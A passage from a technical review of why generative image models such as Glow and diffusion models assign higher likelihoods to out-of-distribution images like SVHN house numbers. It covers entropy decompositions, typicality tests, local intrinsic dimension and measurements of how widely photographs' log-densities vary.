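| Simple novel images | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| More detailed novel images | 2.6 | 0.8 | 3.4 |

The simple novel images have a KL divergence of 0.8 bits per dimension, four times that of the training data. Over 3,072 color values, this comes to about 2,460 bits per image. They still score 1.1 bits per dimension better than the training data because their entropy is much lower.

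The more detailed novel images fit the model just as badly, but their entropy and KL divergence happen to add up to the same total as the training data's. A typicality test checks only this total, which is in the middle of the typical range, so it accepts them. This could be why CIFAR photographs and faces get matching likelihoods under a Glow trained on CelebA. If the photographs fit a model of faces less well than faces do, their entropy must be lower by the same amount. Such matches depend on the model because the KL divergence does, even though the entropy does not. The likelihoods of NotMNIST letters can therefore match those of clothes under a PixelCNN but differ from them under a VAE.

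### What the decomposition can settle

Even a perfect model can produce the reversal. Its KL divergence from the training distribution p is zero, so novel images score better on average whenever

H[p] − H[q] > KL[q, p]

Novel images can have a higher average log-likelihood than normal ones even if most of them do not outscore most normal images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to show that a random novel image outscores a random normal one with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ², where μ is the gap between the average log-likelihoods and σ² is the sum of their variances. The guarantee is weak in practice. For SVHN under Glow, the batch tests implied a gap of about 1.7 standard deviations. If both datasets have the same spread, the inequality guarantees that the novel image scores higher in only 31% of pairs, whereas the measured share was about 94%.

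The decomposition holds for both good and bad models, so it cannot show by itself whether the model is at fault. Answering that would require measuring the two terms separately, which Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem leave to future work because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

Better models give an upper bound on the entropy, because no model's average score can be lower than the entropy. The coarse-to-fine diffusion models of 2025 scored about 2.35 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, so its entropy is at most about 2.35. The 2018 Glow scored 3.46 on held-out photographs, which must include a KL divergence of at least 1.1, slightly more than SVHN's lead of 1.075. Glow was therefore much further from a perfect model than the invented figures suggest, and its error on photographs was large enough to account for the lead. This error may not be the cause, though, since a model that fitted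 photographs better might also give house numbers better scores.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also concede to Zhang and colleagues that a perfect model could not show the reversal if the supports are disjoint, because KL[q, p] would then be infinite. This suggests that poor fit is part of the problem.

The decomposition also helps to explain why some detectors work better when they compare two models. Suppose a second, more general image model averages 3.7 bits per dimension on the training data and 1.8 on the simple novel images. The original model beats it by 0.3 on the training data and loses by 0.5 on the novel images, so the difference ranks them correctly. Entropy has dropped out, because it contributes equally to both models' scores:

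E_q[log p_θ(x) − log r(x)] = KL[q, r] − KL[q, p_θ]

where r is the second model's density. The cancellation is exact only on average, and the method also needs a second model that fits the novel images reasonably well. It can fail badly where plain likelihood succeeds. With a flow trained on SVHN and a second model trained on randomly altered SVHN images, Kamkari and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.302 for CIFAR-10, compared with 0.987 for the flow's likelihood alone.

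### A thread and a sheet

Kamkari and colleagues measure an image's simplicity by its local intrinsic dimension instead of by entropy. The local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the learned distribution extends around the image.

Their example is a model of three-dimensional data that mixes two Gaussians that are far apart. One represents the training data and forms a thin sheet, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a tiny ε in the third. The other represents the novel data and forms a thread, with standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in the other two. The thread has a very small weight δ in the mixture. At its center, the thread is denser than the sheet whenever ε is less than σδ.

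Let σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁷. The density at the center of the thread is then about δσ/ε = 10 times the density at the center of the sheet, but only one sample in a million comes from the thread because its volume is 10⁻⁷ of the sheet's. Reducing ε to 10⁻⁸ would make the thread a hundred times as dense as the sheet without increasing the thread's share of samples.

The entropy decomposition gives the same answer. The thread's entropy is ln 10⁷, or 16.1 nats, below the sheet's. Its KL divergence from the model is ln 10⁶, or 13.8 nats, because the model gives it a millionth of the mass. The thread's average log-likelihood is therefore higher than the sheet's by 2.3 nats, or ln 10. A region with little mass can have a higher likelihood than one with far more mass if its entropy is low enough.

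Points on the thread need not have unusual likelihoods, even though the model almost never generates them. The log-density of this model's samples has a standard deviation of about 1.2 nats, so a log-density 2.3 nats higher still leaves many of those points within the normal range.

The example also shows why the reversal happens in only one direction. If the training data formed the thread and the novel data the sheet, a sheet with a millionth of the mass would have about 10⁻¹³ times the thread's density. To be denser than the thread, the sheet would need nearly all the mass, and then nearly all of the model's samples would be novel data.

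The geometric argument does not explain why the thin region of high density lies around the house-number images. Kamkari and colleagues attribute its location to the bias of flow networks towards local pixel patterns that most images share.

### A test that adds dimension to likelihood

To apply the idea to images, Kamkari and colleagues estimate the local intrinsic dimension around each image. For a flow, they take the image's latent vector and calculate how much the generated image would change if the vector shifted slightly in each of d perpendicular directions. The estimate is the number of directions in which the change exceeds a threshold.

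For a diffusion model, they add slight noise to the image many times and record the direction in which the model would move each noisy copy to remove the noise. These directions point back towards the sheet or thread, so the number of independent directions is how many fewer dimensions it has than the space of all images.

The choice of threshold affects detection performance. Kamkari and colleagues adjust the threshold until the average estimate for 80 training images matches a separate estimate based on the images' nearest neighbors. This threshold gave an AUROC of 0.936 for SVHN under a CIFAR-10 flow, whereas two fixed thresholds gave 0.730 and 0.737.

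Their detector flags an image if its likelihood or dimension is low. High values of both suggest that the region around the image has substantial probability mass. The table gives AUROCs for single images under flows.

| Trained on | OOD images | Likelihood alone | Dimension alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.014 | 0.987 |
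| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |

Diffusion models gave similar results, with an AUROC of 0.944 for SVHN under a CIFAR-10 model. The test is weaker when the novel images are not much simpler than the training images. Under the CIFAR-10 flow, it raised the AUROC from 0.391 to 0.655 for CelebA and from 0.521 to 0.562 for CIFAR-100.

These figures are optimistic. Many pairs of thresholds give the same false-alarm rate, and Kamkari and colleagues report results for the pair that catches the most OOD images. Finding that pair requires labeled OOD images. In all four rows, the combined test does exactly as well as the better of the two single tests, so its advantage there is that it can rely on the better one. The results for dimension alone are more informative. House numbers and digits have lower estimated dimensions than the training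 images, as the explanation predicts, and when the datasets swap roles, the OOD images have the higher estimated dimensions.

### How much of the typical set hypothesis survives

Kamkari and colleagues accept that house numbers lie in dense regions with almost no probability mass, but only under the model's distribution. They find it extremely plausible that no image could be both a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number, so they agree with Zhang and colleagues that the high density the model assigns to house numbers is an error.

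They nevertheless reject poor fit to the photographs as the explanation, because the reversal also appears when the photographs are replaced with the model's own samples, which it fits perfectly. With samples from the CIFAR-10 flow as the normal images, likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.014 for SVHN, and the combined test had 0.950.

This objection to Zhang and colleagues is weak because their own calculation involves a model that fits the training data almost perfectly but is badly wrong about a few novel images. Comparing the novel images with the model's samples would not reveal that error. The two teams agree that the model assigns density where the true distribution has none, and that this region is too small to matter for the average fit. They disagree mainly about whether to call this poor fit.

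### Adding noise to house numbers

In February 2026, Kim and Yoon tested the entropy explanation by changing the entropy of the novel images. They trained Glow models on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, then added Gaussian noise of increasing strength to SVHN images. The AUROC of the one-sided likelihood test rose steadily and was close to 1 once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01, or 2.5 brightness levels out of 255.

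Entropy explains why so little noise is enough. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 brightness levels has an entropy of about 3.4 bits per dimension, and images with independent noise added have at least as much entropy as the noise. So no model can average fewer than about 3.4 bits per dimension on the noisy house numbers, and Glow averages close to that on photographs. High enough entropy rules out a reversal, whatever the model has learned. However, the experiment doesn't show that low entropy causes the original reversal, because noise also changes how well the house numbers fit the model.

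Kim and Yoon turned this into a detector. They compare each test image with the training images, using features from a classifier trained on ImageNet, and add more noise to images that are less similar to their closest match. A residual flow then scores the noisy image. In a second version, they score the noise alone. The table gives AUROCs for five of their ten pairs of datasets.

| Trained on | OOD images | Likelihood | Typicality test | Image plus noise | Noise only | Similarity only |
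|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.887 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.878 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.363 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.608 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |

The noise-only version works about as well as the full one, although the flow never receives the image. Kim and Yoon conclude that entropy, rather than what an image depicts, determines the ranking by likelihood. The result shows that a flow's likelihood depends strongly on the amount of noise. But the information about novelty comes from the similarity score, which works about as well or better without a flow, so the detector's success does little to explain why images of house numbers receive high likelihoods.

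Kim and Yoon also tested whether the flow adds anything when similarity is less reliable. They replaced the real similarity scores with random ones that separated the datasets with an AUROC of only 0.76. Adding a flow trained on SVHN raised the AUROC to 0.78 to 0.82. But the plain likelihood has an AUROC above 0.99 on the same pairs of datasets, so the noise must have hidden most of what the flow could detect.

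Another experiment by Kim and Yoon shows that entropy alone does not explain the rankings. They used pure Gaussian noise of varying strength as the OOD data. Models trained on SVHN detected weaker noise than models trained on CIFAR-10 did, as one would expect if SVHN has lower entropy. But the CelebA model behaved much like the SVHN model, although they consider CelebA's entropy comparable to that of CIFAR-10. They attribute the discrepancy to the KL term, which their theory does not control.

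### Why the reversal is rare in tables

If high dimension caused the reversal, data with fewer dimensions should show it less often. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested flows on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a public benchmark for anomaly detection. Most of these datasets have fewer than 100 features. For each dataset, they trained a constant-volume flow on half the normal records and tested it on the other half together with the anomalies.

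The one-sided likelihood test had an average AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.836 for the best of 13 other detectors. The one-sided test fell below 0.5 only on a dataset of yeast records, where its AUROC was 0.465. The typicality test averaged 0.818 and clearly improved on the one-sided test only for the yeast data.

Kim and colleagues do not count even the yeast data as a genuine reversal, because their definition requires most of the other detectors to beat the likelihood test by a substantial margin. On yeast, eight of the 13 other detectors also fell below 0.5, and the best reached only 0.632, so the anomalies seem hard for any method to find. The definition separates a fault in the likelihood test from a difficult dataset, but it can also exclude datasets whose likelihoods are reversed. The choice of definition makes little difference here, since only one dataset is in dispute.

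Kim and colleagues attribute the rarity to the lower dimension of tables and the weaker correlations between their features. Their theory shows what dimension does in the simplest case. Suppose that the features of normal records are independent and all follow the same distribution p₁, while each feature of the anomalies follows q₁. Under a perfect model, the average log-likelihood of normal records minus that of anomalies is

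d × (KL[q₁, p₁] + H[q₁] − H[p₁])

The number of features, d, multiplies the gap without changing its sign, so more features worsen the reversal when the bracket is negative and improve detection when it is positive.

Two Gaussians with the same mean and variances of 1 and 0.5 illustrate both cases. With exact densities, the one-sided test has these AUROCs:

| Number of features | Wide Gaussian is normal | Narrow Gaussian is normal |
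|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 100 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 |

With only ten features, the test ranks 86% of pairs wrongly when the normal data come from the wide Gaussian. Low dimension therefore can't be the only reason that tabular datasets rarely show the reversal. The anomalies in these datasets must also tend to differ from normal records in some way other than clustering tightly in the middle of them.

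Kim and colleagues also reduced the dimension of images. They described each image by a smaller number of nearly independent components and trained a RealNVP on those:

| Trained on | OOD images | 1,024 components | 512 | 256 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.231 | 0.292 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.084 | 0.116 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.121 | 0.178 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
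| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.954 | 0.914 | 0.862 |

When fewer components are kept, the reversal weakens and detection in the opposite direction gets worse, as the theory predicts. But even with 30 components, which is fewer features than many tabular datasets have, images of house numbers tend to score higher than the training images. Discarding components also removes information from the images, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dimension. The number of components had much less effect when the model was trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10, two datasets that Kim and colleagues believe have similar entropies.

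Data can also be high-dimensional without producing a reversal. The likelihood test had an AUROC of 0.875 on the largest table, which has 1,555 features describing internet advertisements, about half as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 image. The test also worked well on several sets of 512 features that pretrained networks had extracted from images.

In one synthetic experiment, adding dimensions made detection fail, although entropy could not have been the cause. Kim and colleagues used two Gaussians with different means and equal entropies, so a perfect model must give the normal data a higher average likelihood. As the dimension rose into the thousands, the flow's AUROC fell in most settings towards 0.5, the level of guessing. When they swapped the two Gaussians, the AUROC was usually 1. The failure also disappeared when they changed the network's activation function, so they do not attribute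 it to dimension alone.

Images also differ from tables in how strongly their features are correlated. Using distances between nearest neighbors, Kim and colleagues estimate that CIFAR-10 images vary in about 11 independent directions and SVHN images in about 7, out of 3,072. For one table with 21 features, the estimate is 17. These estimates tend to be too low when the true dimension is large, but the contrast is still large. Strong correlations leave many directions in which the training images hardly vary, and these directions account for most of SVHN's likelihood advantage under a Gaussian. A reversal is therefore less likely for a table with few such directions, however many features it has.

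## Whether the likelihoods of natural images concentrate at all

A typical set is informative about single images only if it spans a narrow range of log-likelihoods and still contains nearly all images from the distribution. A Gaussian's typical set does both because the log-likelihoods of its samples concentrate, meaning they barely differ between samples. The log-likelihoods of photographs may not concentrate, since the theorems behind the typical set make assumptions that photographs probably violate. Measurements on ImageNet in 2025 showed that log-likelihoods vary enormously between photographs.

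### Conditions for concentration

Nalisnick and colleagues justified applying the asymptotic equipartition property to a single image by appealing to likelihoods that factorize across its dimensions. Autoregressive models split the log-likelihood into one term per color value, but each term depends on the earlier values, so the terms can rise and fall together.

Suppose each of 3,072 terms has a standard deviation of 2 bits. If the terms are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 0.036 bits. If every pair of terms has a correlation of 0.1, the average has a standard deviation of 0.63 bits, and adding more terms hardly reduces it. The terms could easily be correlated in this way for photographs, because a picture of gravel is hard to predict almost everywhere and a picture of clear sky is easy to predict almost everywhere.

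Wang and colleagues say in a footnote that they know of concentration results only for log-concave distributions and for stationary ergodic processes. They add that neither describes the general distributions that many applications involve.

A process is stationary if its statistics are the same at every position. It is ergodic if averages along one long sequence match averages over all sequences. Choosing one of two coins at random and then tossing only that coin is a stationary process, but not an ergodic one. If one coin is fair and the other lands heads three times in four, the information content settles near 1 bit per toss in half of all long sequences and near 0.811 bits in the other half. The entropy is their average, about 0.906 bits per toss, and almost no long sequence comes close to it. A photograph's subject is a little like the choice of coin, since it affects the whole image.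 Photographs are also not stationary, because the sky is usually at the top.

A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density never curves upward, as with a Gaussian. Under a log-concave distribution, any blend of two images is at least as likely as the less likely of the two. This is implausible for photographs, since a frog superimposed on a truck looks like neither.

### A mixture with a nearly empty typical set

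A simple mixture shows that log-densities can fail to concentrate around a single value, even in high dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, let half the samples come from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and half from a Gaussian with standard deviation 2, both centered at zero. The samples lie in two shells, with radii of about 55 and 111. The wider Gaussian spreads its mass over 2³⁰⁷² times the volume, so its samples have log-densities about 2,130 nats lower on average, or exactly 1 bit per dimension. Within each shell, the log-densities have a standard deviation of only about 39 nats.

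The entropy lies halfway between the two levels, about 1,065 nats, or 27 standard deviations, from each. A typical set with a margin of 850 nats (0.4 bits per dimension) would contain fewer than one sample in a million.

The typicality test fails here. A point 72 units from the center lies in the gap between the shells, where the mixture almost never produces a sample. But the point's information content equals the entropy, so the test scores it as perfectly typical and ranks nearly every genuine sample as more unusual.

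The theorem still applies to large batches, because it is about independent draws. For 10,000 draws from this mixture, the average information content varies around the entropy with a standard deviation of about 11 nats. A batch test can therefore work even if the likelihoods of single images don't concentrate.

### Dual score matching

Finding out whether photographs are more like the Gaussian or the mixture requires a model that gives accurate log-densities for individual images. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli developed one for this purpose in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (2025; presented at NeurIPS, revised January 2026).

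They start from the diffusion model. A good denoiser gives the score, the direction and rate at which log-density rises around a noisy image. But the score describes only local changes. In the two-shell mixture, there are no training data between the shells, so a model can learn the score accurately within each shell and still be wrong about how much denser one shell is than the other.

Adding enough noise makes the shells merge. One can then compare them by following the density from one shell up to a high noise level and back down to the other. To make this possible, the network learns how log-density changes with the noise level as well as with the image. Let y be a clean image x plus Gaussian noise of variance t, and let U(y, t) be the negative log-density of noisy images at that noise level. The two derivatives satisfy

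∇U(y, t) = E[(y − x)/t | y]

∂U/∂t = E[d/(2t) − |y − x|²/(2t²) | y]

where the averages are over the clean images that could have produced y. Training on the first equation amounts to removing noise, as in an ordinary diffusion model. The second equation ties the noise levels together. These equations determine U up to a constant. At the highest noise level, the noisy images follow almost exactly a Gaussian, whose entropy has a known formula, and this fixes the constant.

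Guth and colleagues tested the method on a mixture of two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. With 100,000 samples, ordinary score matching got the relative density of the two shells wrong, while the dual version recovered it.

For images, U is half the inner product of a standard denoising network's input and output, so one pass through the network gives an image's log-density. Scoring 50,000 images takes 12 seconds, compared with more than three hours for a conventional diffusion model.

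### Checks on the learned densities

On 64-by-64-pixel color ImageNet photographs, the model averaged 3.36 bits per dimension. Published scores for other models range from 3.81 for Glow to 2.99 for TarFlow, a recent normalizing flow. Guth and colleagues caution that differences in how researchers prepare the images and calculate the score can change it by half a bit or more, so small differences between models mean little.

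A good average log-density does not show that the values for individual images are reliable. To check this, the team trained two networks on separate halves of the training images and compared the log-densities they gave to the same images. With 10 or 100 training images each, the networks disagreed widely. With 100,000 each, their values differed by only about 0.03 bits per dimension. The networks needed the most training data to agree on the most likely images.

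The values therefore don't depend on which photographs were in the training set. Guth and colleagues acknowledge that both networks' values could still be wrong in the same way. Schirrmeister and colleagues had found that Glow models trained on quite different image collections rank images almost identically, which suggests that networks of one design can share a bias.

### The measured spread

The team then scored the 50,000 ImageNet test images with a version of the model trained on grayscale images, which have 4,096 pixel values each. They report log-densities in decibels per dimension, and the table converts some of them to bits per dimension.

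| Image | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 8.5 |
| Least likely of the example photographs | 7.2 |
| Average test photograph | 4.2 |
| Most likely of the example photographs | −4.3 |
| Constant mid-gray image | −7.8 |

The test photographs span 11.4 bits per dimension, so the most likely one has about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ times the density of the least likely one. Guth and colleagues point out that both can appear in the same 50,000 images only if volume compensates almost exactly for density. Low-density photographs are common because there are so many more possible images like them.

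The log-densities closely follow a Gumbel distribution, with a long tail on the side of likely images. Its fitted scale implies a standard deviation of 1.35 bits per dimension. If the images followed a Gaussian distribution, the standard deviation would be 0.016 bits per dimension with 4,096 dimensions and 0.018 with CIFAR-10's 3,072, regardless of the correlations between pixels. The measured spread is 75 to 85 times as wide.

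Some scores are negative, even though a stored image can't have a probability above 1 and so its true score can't be below zero. This can happen because the model gives densities, which the team converted to bits without adding uniform noise to the pixel values. Without that noise, the density can peak sharply at the exact values that occur in files, especially in flat backgrounds. According to the Gumbel curve, about 1% of photographs have negative scores. Setting those scores to zero would shrink the full range to about 7 bits per dimension but reduce the standard deviation only to about 1.3.

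Errors in the model might explain the rest of the spread, but a model can rarely overestimate the density of a real photograph by much. Let p be the true density and p_θ the model's. Averaged over real photographs, the ratio p_θ(x)/p(x) is at most 1, because this average is the model's total probability in the region where p is positive. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the model overestimates a photograph's log-density by more than k nats is at most e^(−k). For 10 nats, which is less than 0.004 bits per dimension, the chance is below 1 in 20,000.

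If the true log-densities were nearly constant, all photographs would have to be about as likely as those to which the model assigns the highest likelihoods. A tenth of the photographs score below about 2.45 bits per dimension, and the average true score would then also have to be below 2.45. The model's average of 4.2 would be too high by at least 1.75 bits per dimension, which seems unlikely for a model that performs about as well as its best competitors. This argument assumes that the model's total probability is 1, which Guth and colleagues say may not hold exactly.

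### Sparse and textured photographs

The most likely photographs show small objects on blank, often white, backgrounds, and the least likely are full of dense texture. Brightness makes little difference to an image's likelihood, but higher contrast lowers it.

The team also measured sparsity by splitting each image into wavelets, small wave patterns of different sizes and positions. In a sparse image, a few wavelets account for most of the content. Sparser images tended to have higher log-density, and sparsity alone explained a significant part of the variation in log-density.

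Guth and colleagues call for an explanation of the Gumbel shape. Sums of many independent terms follow a bell curve, whereas a Gumbel distribution typically describes the largest of many independent values. They mention one simple model that produces the shape, in which the density is the same in every direction from the center and the distance from the center is exponentially distributed. This model is like a mixture of many shells of different sizes. Halving the distance raises the log-density by almost exactly 1 bit per dimension, the same as the difference between the shells in the two-shell mixture.

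To test whether the learned density is log-concave, the team blended pairs of example images in varying proportions. For likely and moderately likely photographs, adding even a faint trace of the second image reduced the log-density to well below what a log-concave distribution would allow. Blends of densely textured images were slightly more likely than expected, because blending lowers contrast. The learned density is therefore not log-concave, so the concentration theorem for log-concave distributions does not apply to it.

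Photographs also differ in their local dimension. Guth and colleagues define the effective dimension at noise variance t as the expected squared error of the best possible denoiser, divided by t. If images near x form a thin sheet, the denoiser can remove noise perpendicular to the sheet but not noise along it, so the remaining error divided by t is roughly the sheet's dimension. Over a wide range of noise levels, the effective dimension took almost every value between 0 and 4,096. It was low around likely images and nearly full around unlikely ones.

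Kamkari and colleagues used low local dimension to explain why house numbers get high likelihoods under a model of photographs. In the ImageNet results, ordinary photographs with lower local dimension also tend to get higher likelihoods. An image with high likelihood and low local dimension may therefore be novel, or it may be a photograph of a small object against a white wall.

### Smooth functions and log-density

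Another paper from 2025 appears to contradict these results. In *Concentration of Measure for Distributions Generated via Diffusion Models* (2025), Ghane and colleagues argue that images generated by diffusion models do concentrate. Their definition concerns Lipschitz functions, whose value changes by at most L for each unit of distance moved. A distribution has the property if there are constants C and σ such that, for every such function f and every t > 0,

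P(|f(x) − E[f(x)]| > t) ≤ C exp(−(t/(Lσ))²)

The brightness of a pixel and the length of the image vector are both Lipschitz functions with L = 1. The concentration property rules out heavy tails, so extreme values of such functions must be very rare. Ghane and colleagues use this property to explain why ordinary diffusion models struggle to generate heavy-tailed data.

Let t₀ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise from which the diffusion model starts. The theorem states that if no denoising step makes the vector longer, the finished images have the property with C = 2 and σ = t₀. The team couldn't prove that the steps meet this condition, but vector lengths shrank throughout the 256 steps in an experiment on ImageNet. The proof needs a stronger condition, that no step pushes two neighboring vectors apart, and this does not follow from the shrinking lengths.

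Even if the theorem applies, the bound is very loose. With t₀ = 80, as in the experiment, it allows the vector length to differ from its average by more than 80 units with a probability of up to 0.74. For comparison, no image of this size is more than about 111 units from mid-gray when pixel values run from −1 to 1, the usual scale for this model.

The two papers are compatible because a small change in an image can change its log-density enormously. Lu and colleagues eliminated SVHN's lead in likelihood by adding faint noise, which moved each image by only about 0.35 units, with pixel values between 0 and 1. If the lead was as large as in the 2018 experiment, log-density fell by at least 2,290 nats, or about 6,500 nats per unit of distance. With L that large, the inequality places no useful limit on log-density.

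Either kind of concentration can also occur without the other. Ghane and colleagues found that diffusion-generated images have a pattern of variances similar to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. In a Gaussian whose components have exactly these variances, the squared length of a sample has a standard deviation of almost 90% of its mean, even with many components. But the log-densities concentrate as tightly as those of any other Gaussian of the same dimension. The two-shell mixture, by contrast, satisfies the inequality with σ = 40, although its log-densities fall at two levels 2,130 nats apart.

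Ghane and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian to 10,240 generated images from each of 20 ImageNet classes. Linear classifiers trained on samples from these Gaussians were about as accurate as those trained on the images. The mean and covariance of each class therefore seem to be enough for linear classification, but they do not determine how log-density varies.

### Follow-ups in 2026

*Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues, May 2026) extended dual score matching to noise that is correlated between pixels. Such a model can reconstruct damaged images and calculate how likely each reconstruction is.

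In one experiment, a square covering about half of a CelebA face was hidden and filled in many times with three methods. Smoother results had higher log-densities than more textured ones, even though all had to match the same visible pixels. RED-Diff, an existing method that tends toward the most probable solution, produced overly smooth faces with high log-densities. The new model's reconstructions had log-densities close to that of the original photograph.

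A reconstruction can therefore be too likely compared with other versions of the same picture. This suggests a narrower form of typicality, in which log-densities vary little among images with similar content but greatly among photographs in general. The experiment does not establish this, and Zilberstein and colleagues did not remeasure the spread over a whole dataset.

In *Shaping Useful Noise*, Choi, Torralba and colleagues (2026) used the ImageNet model of Guth and colleagues to choose artificial images for training vision systems. They write that natural images "do not occupy a single typical likelihood level", and they prefer artificial datasets that cover the same range of levels as photographs.

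The log-densities of artificial images can be compared with those of real photographs by converting each artificial image's log-density to its percentile among the photographs. If the two distributions match perfectly, the percentiles are spread evenly. The distance from an even spread ranges from 0 to 0.5. Gaussian noise scored 0.5, and the best of nine artificial datasets scored 0.088. Vision systems trained on datasets with a closer match were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.87 between distance and accuracy.

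Choi and colleagues also compared ways of selecting images from a pool of generated images. The effective number of classes was 116 when they chose evenly from each source, 83 when they kept only the most likely images, and 128 when they matched the range of log-densities in real photographs. The most likely images therefore represent the pool's variety poorly.

When the team repeated the scoring with a normalizing flow and with a diffusion model's likelihood bound, the datasets ranked in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.91. This supports the comparison between datasets but doesn't independently confirm how widely the log-densities of photographs vary, because the team calibrated each model against its own scores for ImageNet.

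### Implications for house numbers

The 2018 Glow gives SVHN images an average log-likelihood 1.075 bits per dimension higher than that of CIFAR-10 images. This gap would be about 60 standard deviations of the log-density for a Gaussian, but it is less than one standard deviation of the log-densities measured on ImageNet. If the average SVHN image were ahead of the average ImageNet photograph by the same amount, about 18% of the photographs would still be at least as likely as the average SVHN image.

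To contain 95% of these photographs, a typical set must extend about 2.6 bits per dimension on either side of the entropy. For a Gaussian with the same number of dimensions, 0.03 bits per dimension is enough. Images of house numbers whose log-likelihood is higher by 1.075 bits per dimension would lie well inside the photographs' typical set.

Because the likelihoods of natural images vary this widely, the center of a Gaussian is a poor analogy for simple novel images such as digits. These images may have high likelihoods for the same reason as a photograph of a small object on a blank background, which is a normal part of the data. The wide spread would also help explain why Morningstar and colleagues found that a two-sided test raises false alarms for plain photographs.

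Part of the geometric explanation still holds, because density and volume do offset each other on an enormous scale. Guth and colleagues use this to explain the reversal. The log-density of a kind of image depends mainly on the volume it occupies and little on how common it is, as in the mixture example of Theis and colleagues. But this applies only to kinds of image that have some probability under the distribution. It does not show that the true distribution of photographs gives digits any probability, and Zhang and colleagues deny that it does.

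Applying the ImageNet figures to CIFAR-10 is also partly guesswork. The measured spread is for grayscale images of 64 by 64 pixels, whereas CIFAR-10 images are in color and have a quarter as many pixels. Guth and colleagues trained a separate model on CIFAR-10 and found that its log-densities were also broad and skewed toward likely images, but they don't report the spread. The Gumbel curve fitted less well because CIFAR-10 includes some grayscale photographs, which had exceptionally high log-densities. The three color channels of a grayscale photograph are identical, so only a third of its values can vary freely.

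Glow's batch results imply that SVHN's average log-likelihood is about 1.7 standard deviations above CIFAR-10's, which gives a rough estimate of 0.6 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10's standard deviation. That is less than half the ImageNet figure but about 35 times that of a Gaussian.

Guth and colleagues did not score SVHN images with any of their models. They warn that their training method does not control the learned density away from the training data, so detecting OOD images with it "may be unreliable". A high score for an SVHN image under their CIFAR-10 model would therefore not show that the image's true density is high.
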